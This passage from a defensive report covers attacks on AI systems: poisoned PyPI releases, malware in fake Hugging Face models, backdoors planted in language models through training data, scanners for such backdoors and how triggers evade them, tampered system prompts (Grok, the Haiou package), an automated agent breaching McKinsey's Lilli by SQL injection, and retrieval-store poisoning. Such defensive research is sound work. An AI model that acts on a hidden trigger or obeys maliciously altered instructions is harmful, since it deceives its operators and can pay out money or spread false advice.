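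They then uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM to PyPI, bypassing the project's normal release process. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) states that these versions were available for about 40 minutes before PyPI blocked them. The added code searched each machine for cloud keys, database passwords and other secrets, then sent them to the attackers. People who used LiteLLM's official container image, which packages the program with everything it needs to run, were safe because the image specified exact versions of its dependencies.

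Developers typically download LiteLLM millions of times a day, so forty minutes was long enough to reach many companies. In August, Ofonagoro (2026) reported in *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* that hundreds of thousands of automated build systems may also have been exposed.

Mercor was the first company to confirm that it was a victim of the LiteLLM attack, which security researchers have linked to a group called TeamPCP. *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Mercor's customers included OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and that it described itself as "one of thousands of companies" affected. A different group, Lapsus$, claimed to have taken about four terabytes of Mercor's data. *TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign* (Hartman, 2026) lists the claimed contents as 939 gigabytes of source code,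 a 211-gigabyte user database, and three terabytes of video interviews and identity documents. The intruders reportedly got in with a stolen credential for Mercor's private network.

Meta suspended its work with Mercor after the breach, and OpenAI and Anthropic began investigations, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026). They were concerned that the breach could have revealed how leading developers train their models. Nolan says there are unconfirmed reports that it exposed customers' datasets. By July, Mercor was in talks to double its valuation, according to Dina's *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (2026).

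The public record of this breach shows theft and exposure but contains no evidence that anyone altered training data. *Supply Chain Attack on LiteLLM Exposes AI Data, Disrupts Industry Partnerships* (2026), an AI-written entry in the OECD's incident monitor, also records exposed data.

The same access could still threaten a model's integrity. According to Hartman's summary of an investigation by the cloud-security company Wiz, TeamPCP used an automated tool to test which stolen keys still worked, and within 24 hours began listing the victim's databases, storage folders and user permissions. Someone who wanted to poison a model would start the same way, since they would need to know where the training data was and whether a stolen key could change it. Read permission is enough to steal data, but poisoning it also requires write permission, and companies often give one account both for convenience.

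A supplier like Mercor would be an especially useful place to tamper with training data, because its customers expect new examples from it and already trust them. An intruder could change a few hundred answers before delivery, which can be enough for some backdoors, without entering the customers' systems.

### A second compromise in October

LiteLLM tightened its release process after March, and attackers got through it again seven months later. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) describes how. On 27 May someone at the company accidentally published a file containing the master key to an internal system for running AI agents. Colleagues noticed, removed the file and listed its keys for cancellation, but nobody cancelled the master key.

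On 10 October an attacker used an agent system's GitHub token to take full control of every LiteLLM repository. The system held the token so that it could propose code changes on GitHub, where LiteLLM keeps its code. The token belonged to the organisation's owner and gave far more access than proposing changes requires. The attacker also used this access to collect tokens from two engineers.

The attacker then tried to make the release system build from a malicious repository. The approval rules blocked the change, so the attacker used the owner's token to switch them off. Releases normally also needed approval from an account tied to a physical device in the office. LiteLLM had relaxed that rule earlier that week to publish fixes faster, so any two engineers could start and approve a release. The attacker had two engineers' tokens and used one for each step. Jensen and Wang point out that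 the owner's token could have removed the rule anyway. They believe the attacker used separate identities to attract less attention in the logs.

As a result, LiteLLM acknowledges, its own system "built, signed and published" a malicious release, so the signature was genuine. The October attack also affected the official container images, so users who had been safe in March were not necessarily safe this time. The company noticed after about 80 minutes.

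*Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) cites Wiz's estimate that the compromised LiteLLM release was downloaded about 49,000 times. Within four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing which AI models stolen Amazon credentials could access. Wiz recognised this as a familiar crime in which thieves run AI services at the victim's expense. No organisation had publicly confirmed a breach linked to the release when Martin wrote in late October.

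Much like a software release pipeline, a model retraining pipeline collects material from a set location, builds something from it, waits for approval and publishes the result. At the retailer, an intruder with the right accounts could point the monthly training job at a different folder of tickets and then approve the new model. Requiring two people to approve a model would not help if the intruder held both their tokens.

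Attackers have also used AI packages other than LiteLLM. A separate *Security Update* from LiteLLM (2026) describes an attack in May that put malicious code into more than 170 JavaScript and two Python packages, including one from the French developer Mistral AI. LiteLLM was not affected because it connects to Mistral's service without installing that package.

### Malware and backdoors in downloaded models

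CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that contamination in a shared model endangers everyone who builds on it. An attacker can publish a contaminated model openly and wait for people to download it.

In May 2026 the security company HiddenLayer found a malicious repository on Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models. The repository imitated Privacy Filter, a genuine release from OpenAI, and copied its description almost word for word (HiddenLayer, *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"*, 2026). The main difference was an instruction to run an included script. On Windows, the script displayed fake training output while it fetched a program that stole passwords, browser sessions and cryptocurrency wallets.

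The repository reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer considers these numbers almost certainly inflated, so the download count is not a useful estimate of how many people ran the script. 657 of the accounts that liked the repository had names that followed one of two automatic patterns. HiddenLayer also found six repositories from 24 April with nearly identical scripts and names based on those of popular models such as Qwen and DeepSeek. Hugging Face removed the Privacy Filter imitation after HiddenLayer reported it.

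HiddenLayer describes malware alongside a model and reports no change to the model's parameters. News reports of a "poisoned model" can refer to any of the following.

| Where the attacker hides it | When it acts | What the attacker gains | What can reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A script beside the model, as in the HiddenLayer case | When someone runs the script | Passwords and files from that computer | Reading the script, or watching what it does |
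| Commands inside the model file, as in Hawkins's tests | When software loads the model | Control of the machine that loads it | Checking the file for commands |
| A backdoor in the parameters | When an input contains the trigger | Control over what the model writes or does | Tests of the model's behaviour, if they happen to set it off |

A malicious script and a backdoor in a model's parameters require different responses. A company that has run a malicious script has to wipe the computer and replace every credential stored on it, but models trained elsewhere may be unharmed. If the company finds a backdoor, it has to replace the model and anything it trained from that model, though its computers may be clean. A file format that stores only numbers prevents hidden commands but not backdoors, because a backdoor consists of numbers.

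Hawkins's routes begin with cloud keys, which data scientists often keep on their computers. Password-stealing malware that arrives with a fake model could therefore give an attacker access to the real training data.

### How often attackers poison company models

Of the recent incidents described here, only Mitiga's involves altered training data that reached a working model, and the victim is anonymous. ByteDance alleges tampering with code. The LiteLLM, Mercor and Hugging Face cases involve theft. Tay, Gmail's spam filter and VirusTotal are better-known examples of poisoning, but those incidents are older and the systems were open to the public. Confirmed poisoning of a company's own model is very rare in the public record, and in none of these cases did an attacker use training data to plant a backdoor in a named company's language model.

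Attackers may have little reason to poison training data. In both LiteLLM attacks, they had credentials that might have let them change data, but investigators saw them look for more credentials, data to copy and AI services to use for free. Stolen data can bring in money within days, while a poisoner has to wait for the next training run, hope that the company deploys the model, and then find a way to profit from it. Theft is easier for criminals who want quick money, which probably explains much of the gap.

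It is weaker evidence about attackers who want lasting influence over a particular system. They gain nothing from being noticed, unlike extortion gangs, which announce their thefts to put pressure on victims. Backdoored models also pass ordinary accuracy tests, and the attacker's changes appear in the logs under legitimate accounts. Even in Mitiga's case, the investigators describe seeing the attack on the website but do not mention anyone noticing strange behavior from the model.

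The number of confirmed cases is therefore a minimum, and nobody can work out the true number from it. A company that finds an intruder in its storage can often tell from the logs which files they copied, but it needs a trustworthy earlier version to tell whether they also changed any. If the retailer had kept only the latest version of its tickets, it would have to report a theft without knowing whether anyone had also poisoned its data.

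## Detecting tampering before a model is deployed

Before the retailer releases each month's model, it can check the tickets, the training code and the finished model for tampering. No single check covers all three, and several would miss a false ticket that a customer and a staff member entered through the normal screens.

| Check | What it needs | What it can flag | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
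| Hashes and access logs | Storage logs, and a fingerprint of each file from an earlier date | Files that someone changed or replaced | Data that was false from the start |
| Signed provenance | Signed records from the systems that collect data, build code and train models | Files from an unexpected source | Bad data or code that went through the expected system |
| Data filters | The dataset, and usually a model to run it through | Duplicates, odd wording, examples with an unusual effect on the model | Poison that resembles ordinary examples |
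| Scan of model files | The model file and any scripts beside it | Malware | Backdoors in the parameters |
| Scan of the parameters | The parameters, and time to run the model | Some backdoors, depending on the scanner | Backdoors unlike those the scanner was designed to find |
| Comparison with the last model | Both models and a fixed set of test cases | Changes in everyday behaviour | Triggers that the test cases don't contain |

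### Hashes and access logs

A hash is a short code that a program computes from a file's contents. Changing even one label in a dataset changes its hash. The retailer can record the hash when a dataset is ready and compute it again just before training. Comparing the two hashes would have caught the overwritten dataset in Mitiga's case, provided that the website's account could not also overwrite the recorded hash.

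If the retailer computes hashes only at the end of the month, an intruder can edit tickets before then, and the hashes will match the edited versions. Hashing each ticket as it closes leaves an intruder much less time to edit it undetected.

Access logs show which account made each change and when. Attackers often use legitimate logins, so a useful alert has to be specific. For example, it could trigger when the upload page's account writes to the ticket folder. *Towards Secure MLOps* reviews earlier advice to combine full logging with strict access control. The survey also recommends keeping versions of data and code so that a team can roll back when a model gets worse.

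### Signed provenance and the TanStack attack

Provenance is a verifiable record of where data, code or a model came from and who changed it. For each new model, the retailer's training system could record the hashes of the dataset and the finished model file, the training code version and the starting model, then sign the record with a digital key. The deployment software would reject any model without a matching record. This would block the swap that Hawkins demonstrated on SageMaker, because the replacement file would have a different hash.

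LiteLLM's October release was unsafe despite its genuine signature. The same problem had already affected TanStack, a family of open-source JavaScript libraries, in May 2026. InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026) reports that the attackers published 84 malicious package versions in six minutes. The attack was part of the same campaign that reached Mistral AI's packages.

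SLSA (2026), the project that maintains a standard for build records, confirms that the malicious packages carried valid ones. TanStack's automated build system ran code from an outsider's proposed change with the project's permissions. That code planted altered files in a cache of components that the release job later reused. During the release, the attackers' code took the job's identity token from the machine's memory and used it to publish packages and sign their records. The records correctly listed TanStack's repository, its release workflow and GitHub's build machines, so a customer who checked for the expected builder would have accepted them.

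According to SLSA, the build system reached only Level 2 of the standard, although several news reports stated that the records met Level 3. At Level 2, a hosted build service signs the record. This stops impostors who publish a package under a familiar name, since they can't produce a record from the real repository. Level 3 also requires the service to keep builds from influencing one another or reaching the signing key. That would have blocked the cache attack, but it would not have fixed the setting that let an outsider's code run with the project's permissions. A record at any level also doesn't show that the source code is harmless.

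Both release runs failed, but packages appeared while they were running. SLSA estimates that an alert for that combination would have caught the attack within minutes. The project also recommends rebuilders, independent parties that build the same source code on their own machines, which a poisoned cache cannot affect. If their result differs from the published one, something went wrong in one of the builds. This comparison is harder with a model because two training runs on the same data often produce slightly different parameters.

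If a false ticket were already in the retailer's folder when training started, the record would be accurate and validly signed, but the dataset it described would be poisoned. The retailer could still use the record later to find every model it had trained on that ticket.

### How many examples people would have to read

The simplest way to check the data itself is to have people read a random sample. Suppose that 1,000,000 examples include 250 poisoned ones, the number of documents that was enough in the pretraining experiment by Souly and colleagues. Each randomly chosen example then has a 0.025% chance of being poisoned, and the probability that a sample of n examples contains at least one is about

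1 − (1 − 0.00025)ⁿ

If the retailer inspects 1,000 examples, it has about a 22% chance of finding at least one poisoned item. To raise that chance to 95%, it would have to inspect about 12,000. Both figures assume that reviewers recognise every poisoned item they see. If they recognise only half, they would have to inspect about 24,000 to have the same 95% chance.

A sample of 12,000 would contain three of the 250 poisoned examples on average. Deleting those three would barely change the model, so they are useful mainly as a warning and as a pattern to search for in the rest of the data.

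Some poisoned examples look legitimate to reviewers. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley et al., 2025) describes clean-label attacks, in which a human judge would consider every altered example correctly labelled. At the retailer, these examples could be tickets from customers who were entitled to their refunds and all used the same unusual phrase.

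The retailer can improve its odds of finding a false ticket by sampling from a group where false tickets are more likely. If all 250 are among 50,000 tickets that ended in a refund without proof of return, they make up 0.5% of that group, and a random sample of about 600 has a 95% chance of including at least one. This depends on guessing correctly what the attacker wants.

### Clustering a model's activations

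Automated filters can check every training example. The simplest remove duplicates and text with unusual words, which catches careless attackers but not those who vary their wording. *GradSentry* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested ONION, an older defence that deletes words that make a sentence less predictable. When the trigger was a Biblical writing style, with no odd word to delete, the backdoor still worked 93% to 99% of the time.

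Other filters examine how a model processes each example. *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) introduced the best-known of these, activation clustering, for use on classifiers. In one test, the researchers added a signature to positive film reviews and labelled them negative, so that the classifier would learn to label any review containing the signature as negative. The classifier then gives genuine negative reviews and poisoned ones the same label for different reasons, and this difference shows in its activations, the numbers it computes before producing a label.

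The method first trains a network on the untrusted data. It then runs every training example through the network and saves the activations from the last layer before the answer. For each label, it compresses these activations to ten numbers per example and divides the examples into two clusters. Even clean data gets divided this way, so the final step is to decide whether one of the clusters contains the poisoned examples.

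Chen and colleagues compared three ways to decide whether a cluster was poisoned. The first was to check whether it was unusually small, since clean data tended to split more evenly. Size alone could mislead, because clean classes split as unevenly as 70 to 30, and one class of traffic signs with 30% poison split 71 to 29. The second was to check whether the two clusters were unusually far apart. The third, and most reliable, was to train a new network without the suspect cluster and have it classify the excluded examples. The network gave clean examples their original label and usually gave poisoned ones the label they had before the attacker changed it.

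The researchers tested the clustering method on handwritten digits, traffic signs and film reviews, with between 10% and 33% of a class poisoned. It separated poisoned digits from clean ones with 99.97% accuracy when 10% were poisoned, compared with 58.6% for clustering the raw images. It made no mistakes on the film reviews or on the traffic signs in the main test.

Later work found weaknesses in this method. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) notes that the clusters overlap when the trigger is subtle, such as a single changed pixel. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) applied the method to backdoors that occur in image models without any attack, and found that sets of clean images often looked more suspicious than sets that included backdoor samples. The original tests also used poisoned shares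 hundreds of times larger than 250 in a million, and support tickets have free-text answers instead of a few labels.

### A 2026 filter for fine-tuning data

Zhao and colleagues designed GradSentry for language models, and it scores each example without comparing it with others. For every example, it computes the gradient, a table of the changes that training on this example would make to the model's output layer. It then breaks the table down into 16 main directions of change with sizes σ₁ to σ₁₆. Dividing each size by their total gives shares p₁ to p₁₆, and the score is

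H = −(p₁ log p₁ + … + p₁₆ log p₁₆) / log 16

H is close to 0 if nearly all the change lies in one direction, and 1 if it spreads evenly over all 16. Poisoned examples tend to score higher. The researchers attribute this to each one having to teach the normal task and the link between trigger and response at once. The filter plots how many examples have each score, finds the dip between the low and high groups, and removes every example that scores above it.

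The tests of GradSentry on Llama-2-7B covered all 16 combinations of four question-and-answer datasets and four kinds of trigger. With 10% of the data poisoned and no filter, the backdoors worked between 50% and 99.5% of the time. GradSentry removed every poisoned example in all 16 combinations, and the success rate fell to zero. GraCeFul, the best earlier method of this kind, missed about 11% of the poisoned examples on one dataset.

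False alarms varied much more. On three datasets, about 5% or less of what GradSentry removed was clean. On the fourth, WebQA, the published scores imply that more than 40% of the removed examples were clean, which amounts to roughly 9% of all the clean examples. At that rate, a filter run on a million tickets would remove about 90,000 clean ones along with the 250 poisoned ones. The retailer might accept this, since it has plenty of tickets, but its staff could not review every ticket removed.

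The smallest poisoned share in these tests was 1%, which is 40 times as high as 250 in a million. At the lower rate, the plot of scores would probably have no second group, and the filter would fall back on a preset threshold. Every attack also taught the model to add the same malicious link to its answers, but a refund is a normal response to a ticket and may produce a much less distinctive gradient. The filter is fast enough, since at 20 to 50 milliseconds per example, checking a month's 20,000 tickets would take less than 20 minutes.

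### Scanning model files

The next checks apply to the model itself, whether the retailer downloaded or trained it. A malware scanner examines the model file and any accompanying scripts for code that would run when someone opens them. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) recommends this as the first defence against tampered model files, and the company runs such scans on prominent models in its catalogue. A clean result does not rule out backdoors in the model's parameters.

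### Microsoft's backdoor scanner

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) presents a scanner that checks a model's parameters for backdoors without needing examples of the trigger. It relies on the paper's finding that backdoored models tend to memorise their poisoned training examples. The scanner works in four steps.

1. It gives the model only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message and lets it continue, 510 times with different settings. The output often includes whole training examples, with the trigger in them.
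2. It groups similar outputs and collects pieces of text that keep recurring in the largest group.
3. It puts each piece in front of a few ordinary prompts and measures the effect on the model. The ten pieces with the strongest signs of being a trigger go on to the last step.
4. It tries these ten on a further set of prompts. If one of them changes the model's behaviour enough, the scanner reports a backdoor.

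The score in step 3 is γA + δE + ζD averaged over the prompts, where γ, δ and ζ are fixed weights. A low score is suspicious. A measures how much the ordinary prompt draws on the candidate text inside the model. In a backdoored model, A is low for the true trigger because the model processes the trigger almost separately from the rest. E measures how unpredictable the output is, and it falls sharply if the trigger leads to one fixed response. D measures how likely the model is to still give its normal answer.

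The main test used 41 models that gave the same hostile sentence whenever a fixed string appeared. The researchers had poisoned 39 and downloaded the other two. In step 4, the scanner asked these models 24 unrelated questions, such as the capital of France and the boiling point of water, and checked whether a candidate trigger made the answers similar. It found 36 of the 41 backdoors, or 88%. Two of the five misses occurred because step 2 lost the trigger. In the other three, step 3 selected other text instead, usually a piece of the hostile sentence.

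Six more models wrote insecure code when the prompt gave a certain year, and the scanner detected five of them. One of the strings it found did not resemble the real trigger but still more than doubled the rate of insecure code. Backdoors often respond to inexact versions of their triggers. In the smallest model, a single fragment of the trigger set off the backdoor about half the time, so a scanner can detect a backdoor without recovering the whole trigger.

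Bullwinkel and colleagues also ran two other scanners, BAIT and ICLScan, on most of the models with the hostile sentence. BAIT tries to reconstruct the attacker's response from the model's predictions, and ICLScan tests how easily a model learns a dummy backdoor from its prompt.

| Model | Poisoned copies | Microsoft's scanner | BAIT | ICLScan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | 6 | 83% | Did not finish in 24 hours | 67% |
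| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 1.5 billion | 6 | 67% | 43% | 0% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 100% | 92% | 33% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 12 | 83% | 77% | 42% |

The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, though one came close to the threshold. This is a small sample, since a scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 13.

The detection rate probably also overstates how well the scanner would work against a careful attacker. In the main test, half of the fine-tuning examples were poisoned, and all of these contained the same trigger and response, which makes them easy to memorise. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, found only weak evidence of memorisation in their own backdoored model, where about 5% of the training examples contained the trigger.

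The final step is less general than the first three. It used one measure for repeated answers and another for insecure code, so finding a refund backdoor would require writing a measure that counts improper refunds. Microsoft describes the scanner as one part of a wider defence and notes that it needs the model's files. If the retailer fine-tunes through its supplier's service and never receives the parameters, only the supplier can run the scan.

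### Newer scanners and harder triggers

In September 2026, Haselhorst and colleagues published an approach that doesn't depend on memorisation. They take a public model they assume is clean and train it to reproduce the suspect model's internal activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Few if any of these prompts will contain the trigger, so the copy learns the suspect's normal behaviour without the backdoor. They then run both models on a larger set of prompts and rank the prompts by how much the two models' activations differ. Prompts close to the trigger should rank highest.

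The researchers ranked 518 groups of prompts for each suspect model. The method scored between 0.30 and 0.80 on eight backdoored models, where 1 is a perfect top ten and random order scores 0.01 to 0.02. It scored 0.34 on a model with the same kind of hostile-sentence backdoor as in Microsoft's main test. The researchers had deliberately included a few groups related to the triggers, reasoning that any large collection would contain some. The method also produces a top ten for a clean model, so an investigator still has to read the list and judge whether it is evidence of a backdoor.

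Three kinds of trigger can defeat a scanner that looks for a single fixed string, as Microsoft's does:

- **Two-part triggers.** The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research programme, describes test models that respond only when one phrase is in the system prompt and another is in the user's message. A scanner that tries one string at a time could test each half and see nothing. The method of Haselhorst and colleagues scored 0.32 on a model that needed both a claimed link to the federal government and a request for a policy position.
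- **Triggers based on meaning.** Haselhorst and colleagues had more success with these. On three such models, including one that reacted to users in emotional distress, their method scored between 0.44 and 0.74. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work backwards from a known harmful action to the situation that sets it off, which would suit the retailer, since it knows that it fears improper refunds. This worked on simple artificial backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.
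- **Fine-tuning as the trigger.** *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites a backdoor that stays inactive until someone fine-tunes the model. The retailer should therefore scan the model after its own training as well as when it arrives from the supplier.

Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who knows about Microsoft's scanner can also train a model to ignore inputs that nearly match the trigger. Finding a working trigger is strong evidence of a backdoor, but a scan that finds nothing should only slightly raise the retailer's confidence in a model from an unknown source.

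### Comparing the new model with the last one

The last check before release is to run the new model and the current one on the same test cases and compare their actions. Staff could write 2,000 refund requests that should be refused under company policy. If the current model pays 10 of them and the new one pays 40, the retailer should find out what changed in the month's tickets before releasing the new model. Staff must take the correct answers from the written policy, since recent tickets may be poisoned too.

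Small changes can add up without setting off an alarm if each new model is compared only with the last one. If the alarm requires a rise of one percentage point and the share of improper refunds rises by 0.3 points a month, the share can rise 3.6 points in a year with no alarm. Also comparing each new model with a fixed older one avoids this.

These tests still miss a backdoor unless a test case contains the trigger. But the retailer holds the training data, so unlike someone scanning a downloaded model, it doesn't have to extract candidate triggers from the model. It can list unusual phrases that recur in tickets with refunds, add each one to requests that the model should refuse, and see whether any of them makes the model issue a refund. This is the last step of Microsoft's scanner, with refunds as the measure. It should work for fixed phrases, though none of these studies tested it on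 refunds.

### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to take measures, where appropriate, to "prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" attacks that manipulate training data (data poisoning) or the pre-trained components used in training (model poisoning). The Act does not name particular tools or set a detection rate. For systems that keep learning in use, the article also requires providers to reduce the risk that biased outputs feed back into later inputs.

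The duty was due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment that took effect on 27 July postponed it, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). It will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in the Act's list of high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. The retailer's agent, which answers customers and pays small refunds, is probably not high-risk, so Article 15 would not apply to it.

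### What to do when a check finds something

The retailer should first take the suspect model out of service and have staff handle refunds. It should also stop the monthly training job, which would otherwise use the same tickets again. It needs to keep the model, its dataset and the logs as evidence, in storage that the suspect accounts can't write to.

Investigators can then use the training record to identify the dataset and trace its false tickets to the accounts and logins that created or changed them. The records also show which other models the retailer trained on those tickets or on top of the suspect model. If each month's training continues from the previous month's model, every model since the first false ticket is suspect.

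The developers should restore the newest version from before that ticket, though that version may be several months old. Its knowledge of the refund rules may be out of date, but they can correct much of that through the system prompt and the policy library. They should block the route the attacker used before they restart training.

The surest way to replace the model is to remove the false tickets and train again from the supplier's original. Chen and colleagues repaired their digit classifier more quickly by giving the poisoned images their correct labels and training the existing network on them. This took 14 passes through those images, compared with 80 passes through the whole dataset for training from scratch. Error rates fell from about a third to under 2%. The method relied on clustering having found nearly all the poisoned images, so a company that has found only three false tickets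 out of 250 could not repair its model this way.

Removing a backdoor without knowing the trigger is less dependable. The experiments with command-line agents showed that a backdoor can survive extensive training on clean data. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports better results from targeted latent adversarial training, but only for the models in that experiment. This method disturbs a model's internal activations and trains it to behave well anyway.

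Removing the backdoor directly is also difficult. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models that switched from English to French or German after a trigger. Some internal features detected the trigger almost perfectly, but switching off many of them rarely stopped the change of language. Features in the main channel between the model's layers gave more control.

Before the retrained model goes live, the retailer should run all the checks again and add any trigger it found to the fixed tests. If the retrained model still responds to that trigger even though no ticket contains it, the backdoor probably came with the supplier's model, and the retailer needs a different base model.

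## Changing prompts and stored documents without retraining

An attacker who can't reach the training data may still be able to edit what the model reads when it runs, such as the retailer's system prompt or policy library. Many agents also have a memory, which is notes they save in one conversation and read in later ones. Editing any of these doesn't change the model's parameters, so every check on the model file would still pass.

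A fraudster with write access to the system prompt could delete the rule that only staff may order a change of payout account. The agent would use the edited prompt in its next conversation. To get a similar result through false tickets, the fraudster would probably need hundreds of them and would have to wait for the monthly training.

| What the attacker changes | When it takes effect | Whom it affects | How long it lasts | How to undo it |
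|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | After the next training run and release | Everyone, or only inputs with the trigger | As long as the company uses that model or trains on that data | Find the false data and retrain |
| System prompt | In the next conversation | Everyone who uses the agent | Until someone restores it, even if the company replaces the model | Restore the earlier version |
| Document in the retrieval store | Once the system has indexed it | Anyone whose question brings it up | Until someone removes it | Remove it, along with anything the system derived from it |
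| Saved memory | In the next conversation that uses it | Usually one user, or everyone if users share the memory | Until it expires or someone deletes it | Delete the entry, if anyone notices it |

Restoring a prompt takes minutes, but it doesn't bring back money that the agent paid out in the meantime.

### Two changes to Grok's prompt

Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, shows how fast such a change can take effect and be reversed. In February 2025, Grok briefly refused to use sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Fortune (2025) reported that an xAI co-founder told users an employee had changed the system prompt without asking anyone for confirmation. Users found the new instruction because they could read Grok's prompt, and xAI removed it.

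In May someone changed the prompt again, and Grok began bringing up theories about "white genocide" in South Africa. According to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025), xAI called the change unauthorised and had investigated and reversed it by the next day. The company already required a review of prompt changes, but whoever made this one bypassed it. In a statement quoted by VentureBeat, xAI promised further checks and said it would publish its prompts on GitHub.

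Both changes were crude enough for the public to notice. An instruction to be slightly more generous with one kind of refund would have attracted less attention.

An attacker can also change instructions on an employee's computer. *Hidden AI instructions could create a new enterprise security risk* (Drimel, 2026) describes Haiou, a package that people install to remove the restrictions on Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Haiou also alters the agent's trusted instructions so that the agent keeps advertising an outside AI service. The security company Check Point, which discovered Haiou, calls this "prompt adware". The changes are ordinary language in prompts and configuration files, so a scanner that looks only for malicious code could miss them.

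### How a testing agent got into McKinsey's Lilli

The consulting firm McKinsey built Lilli, an internal AI system that lets its consultants chat with a model, analyse documents and search the firm's research. *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform*, by the start-up CodeWall, describes how CodeWall's automated testing agent got into Lilli on 28 February 2026, starting with only a domain name.

The agent first found public documentation for more than 200 endpoints, the addresses at which Lilli's software accepts requests. Of these, 22 required no login, and one of the 22 saved users' searches to the production database. The software handled the search terms safely but copied the names of the data fields straight into its database command, so anyone who sent a request could alter the command, a long-known flaw called SQL injection. Over 15 attempts, the agent used the database's error messages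 to work out how the command was built, until the database returned real data.

CodeWall says the agent could read and write the entire production database within two hours. The agent also combined the injection flaw with a missing permission check to read individual employees' search histories, which is horizontal privilege escalation. CodeWall's founder, Paul Price, told The Stack that the whole attack cost $20 in model use.

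By CodeWall's count, the exposed data included 46.5 million chat messages, 57,000 user accounts, 728,000 files and 3.68 million passages from the documents that Lilli searches. The system prompts were in the same database, so an attacker could have rewritten Lilli's instructions with a single database command, without releasing new code.

CodeWall reported the flaws to McKinsey on 1 March. On 2 March, McKinsey's head of security replied, and the firm closed the open endpoints, took its development environment offline and blocked public access to the documentation. CodeWall published its account on 9 March.

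### What is disputed about Lilli

McKinsey confirmed the vulnerability and said it had fixed it within hours. It also said an investigation with an outside forensics firm found "no evidence" that CodeWall or any other unauthorised party had accessed client data or confidential client information. A person close to McKinsey told the Financial Times that the 728,000 files were stored separately and "never at risk" (*McKinsey rushes to fix AI system after hacker exposes flaws*). If so, CodeWall's agent would have seen only a list of their names.

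These statements conflict less than they seem to, because CodeWall mostly describes what its agent could have reached, while McKinsey describes what its investigators found had been accessed. *CodeWall says it hacked McKinsey's AI platform. Here's what holds up*, a sceptical review of the claims, makes this distinction and adds that the large totals might count database rows rather than records the agent retrieved. McKinsey's statement covers client data but doesn't mention prompts or employees' data, although CodeWall describes receiving at least one real employee identifier.

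CodeWall did not publish the exact requests it sent, so outsiders can't repeat the attack or check each number. It also had a commercial reason to make the result sound dramatic, since it sells this kind of testing and Price is its only employee. However, Price says McKinsey's staff read and amended the post before agreeing on a publication date. If so, they had a chance to object to the figures, but they did not necessarily confirm them.

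Nobody has reported that CodeWall or anyone else altered a prompt. The number of writable prompts is uncertain. Wharton's *Two Early 2026 AI Exposures* (2026) puts it at 95, but CodeWall's post uses that figure for "configs" covering 12 types of model and doesn't state how many prompts its agent could have changed.

### An ordinary web flaw with unusual consequences

D'Angelo argues in *McKinsey's Lilli Looks More Like an API Security Failure* that the Lilli incident was an ordinary software failure. The agent got in through public documentation, missing logins and an unsafe database command, without having to trick the model. Any of several standard fixes would have stopped it. On this view, calling the incident an AI hack could lead companies to look for exotic defences when they should be testing their web applications.

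Wharton puts more weight on the risk that an attacker could then have changed Lilli's instructions. Consultants would have kept trusting it, which could have affected the advice they gave clients. Wharton calls this an attack on the integrity of corporate decisions, and recommends that companies ask after any breach whether someone altered the model's behaviour and whether they need to recheck its answers.

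D'Angelo's explanation of the break-in is the better supported of the two, and he agrees that the AI system increased the possible damage. This danger is not entirely new, since attackers have long been able to change an application's behaviour by editing settings in its database. But most settings have effects that someone can check. If an intruder changed the retailer's prices, for example, the accounts would soon look wrong. An altered prompt is harder to notice because it can shift thousands of answers slightly, and each one may look like a reasonable judgment.

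Whether a modified prompt leaves a trace depends on whether the company records changes to its database and keeps old versions of its prompts, so CodeWall's claim that it leaves no trace in the logs is too strong. McKinsey hasn't said publicly whether it did either of these things.

### Adding false passages to a retrieval store

Experiments on retrieval stores show that an attacker can mislead a system with very few documents. In PoisonedRAG, the best-known attack of this kind, researchers added five false texts per targeted question to a store of millions. *Factual Yet One-Sided* (2026) reports success rates of 90% to 97%. A large store offers little protection because the search retrieves the passages most similar to the question, and the attacker writes the false ones to match it.

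A more recent experiment got a much lower figure. In *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases*, Yingyan He (2026) tested a system that answers questions about UK building rules. It used LightRAG, open-source software that searches both the text of documents and a graph of how the people, things and rules in the text relate. For each of the 150 test questions, the false passages gave a wrong value, such as the wrong width for an escape stair.

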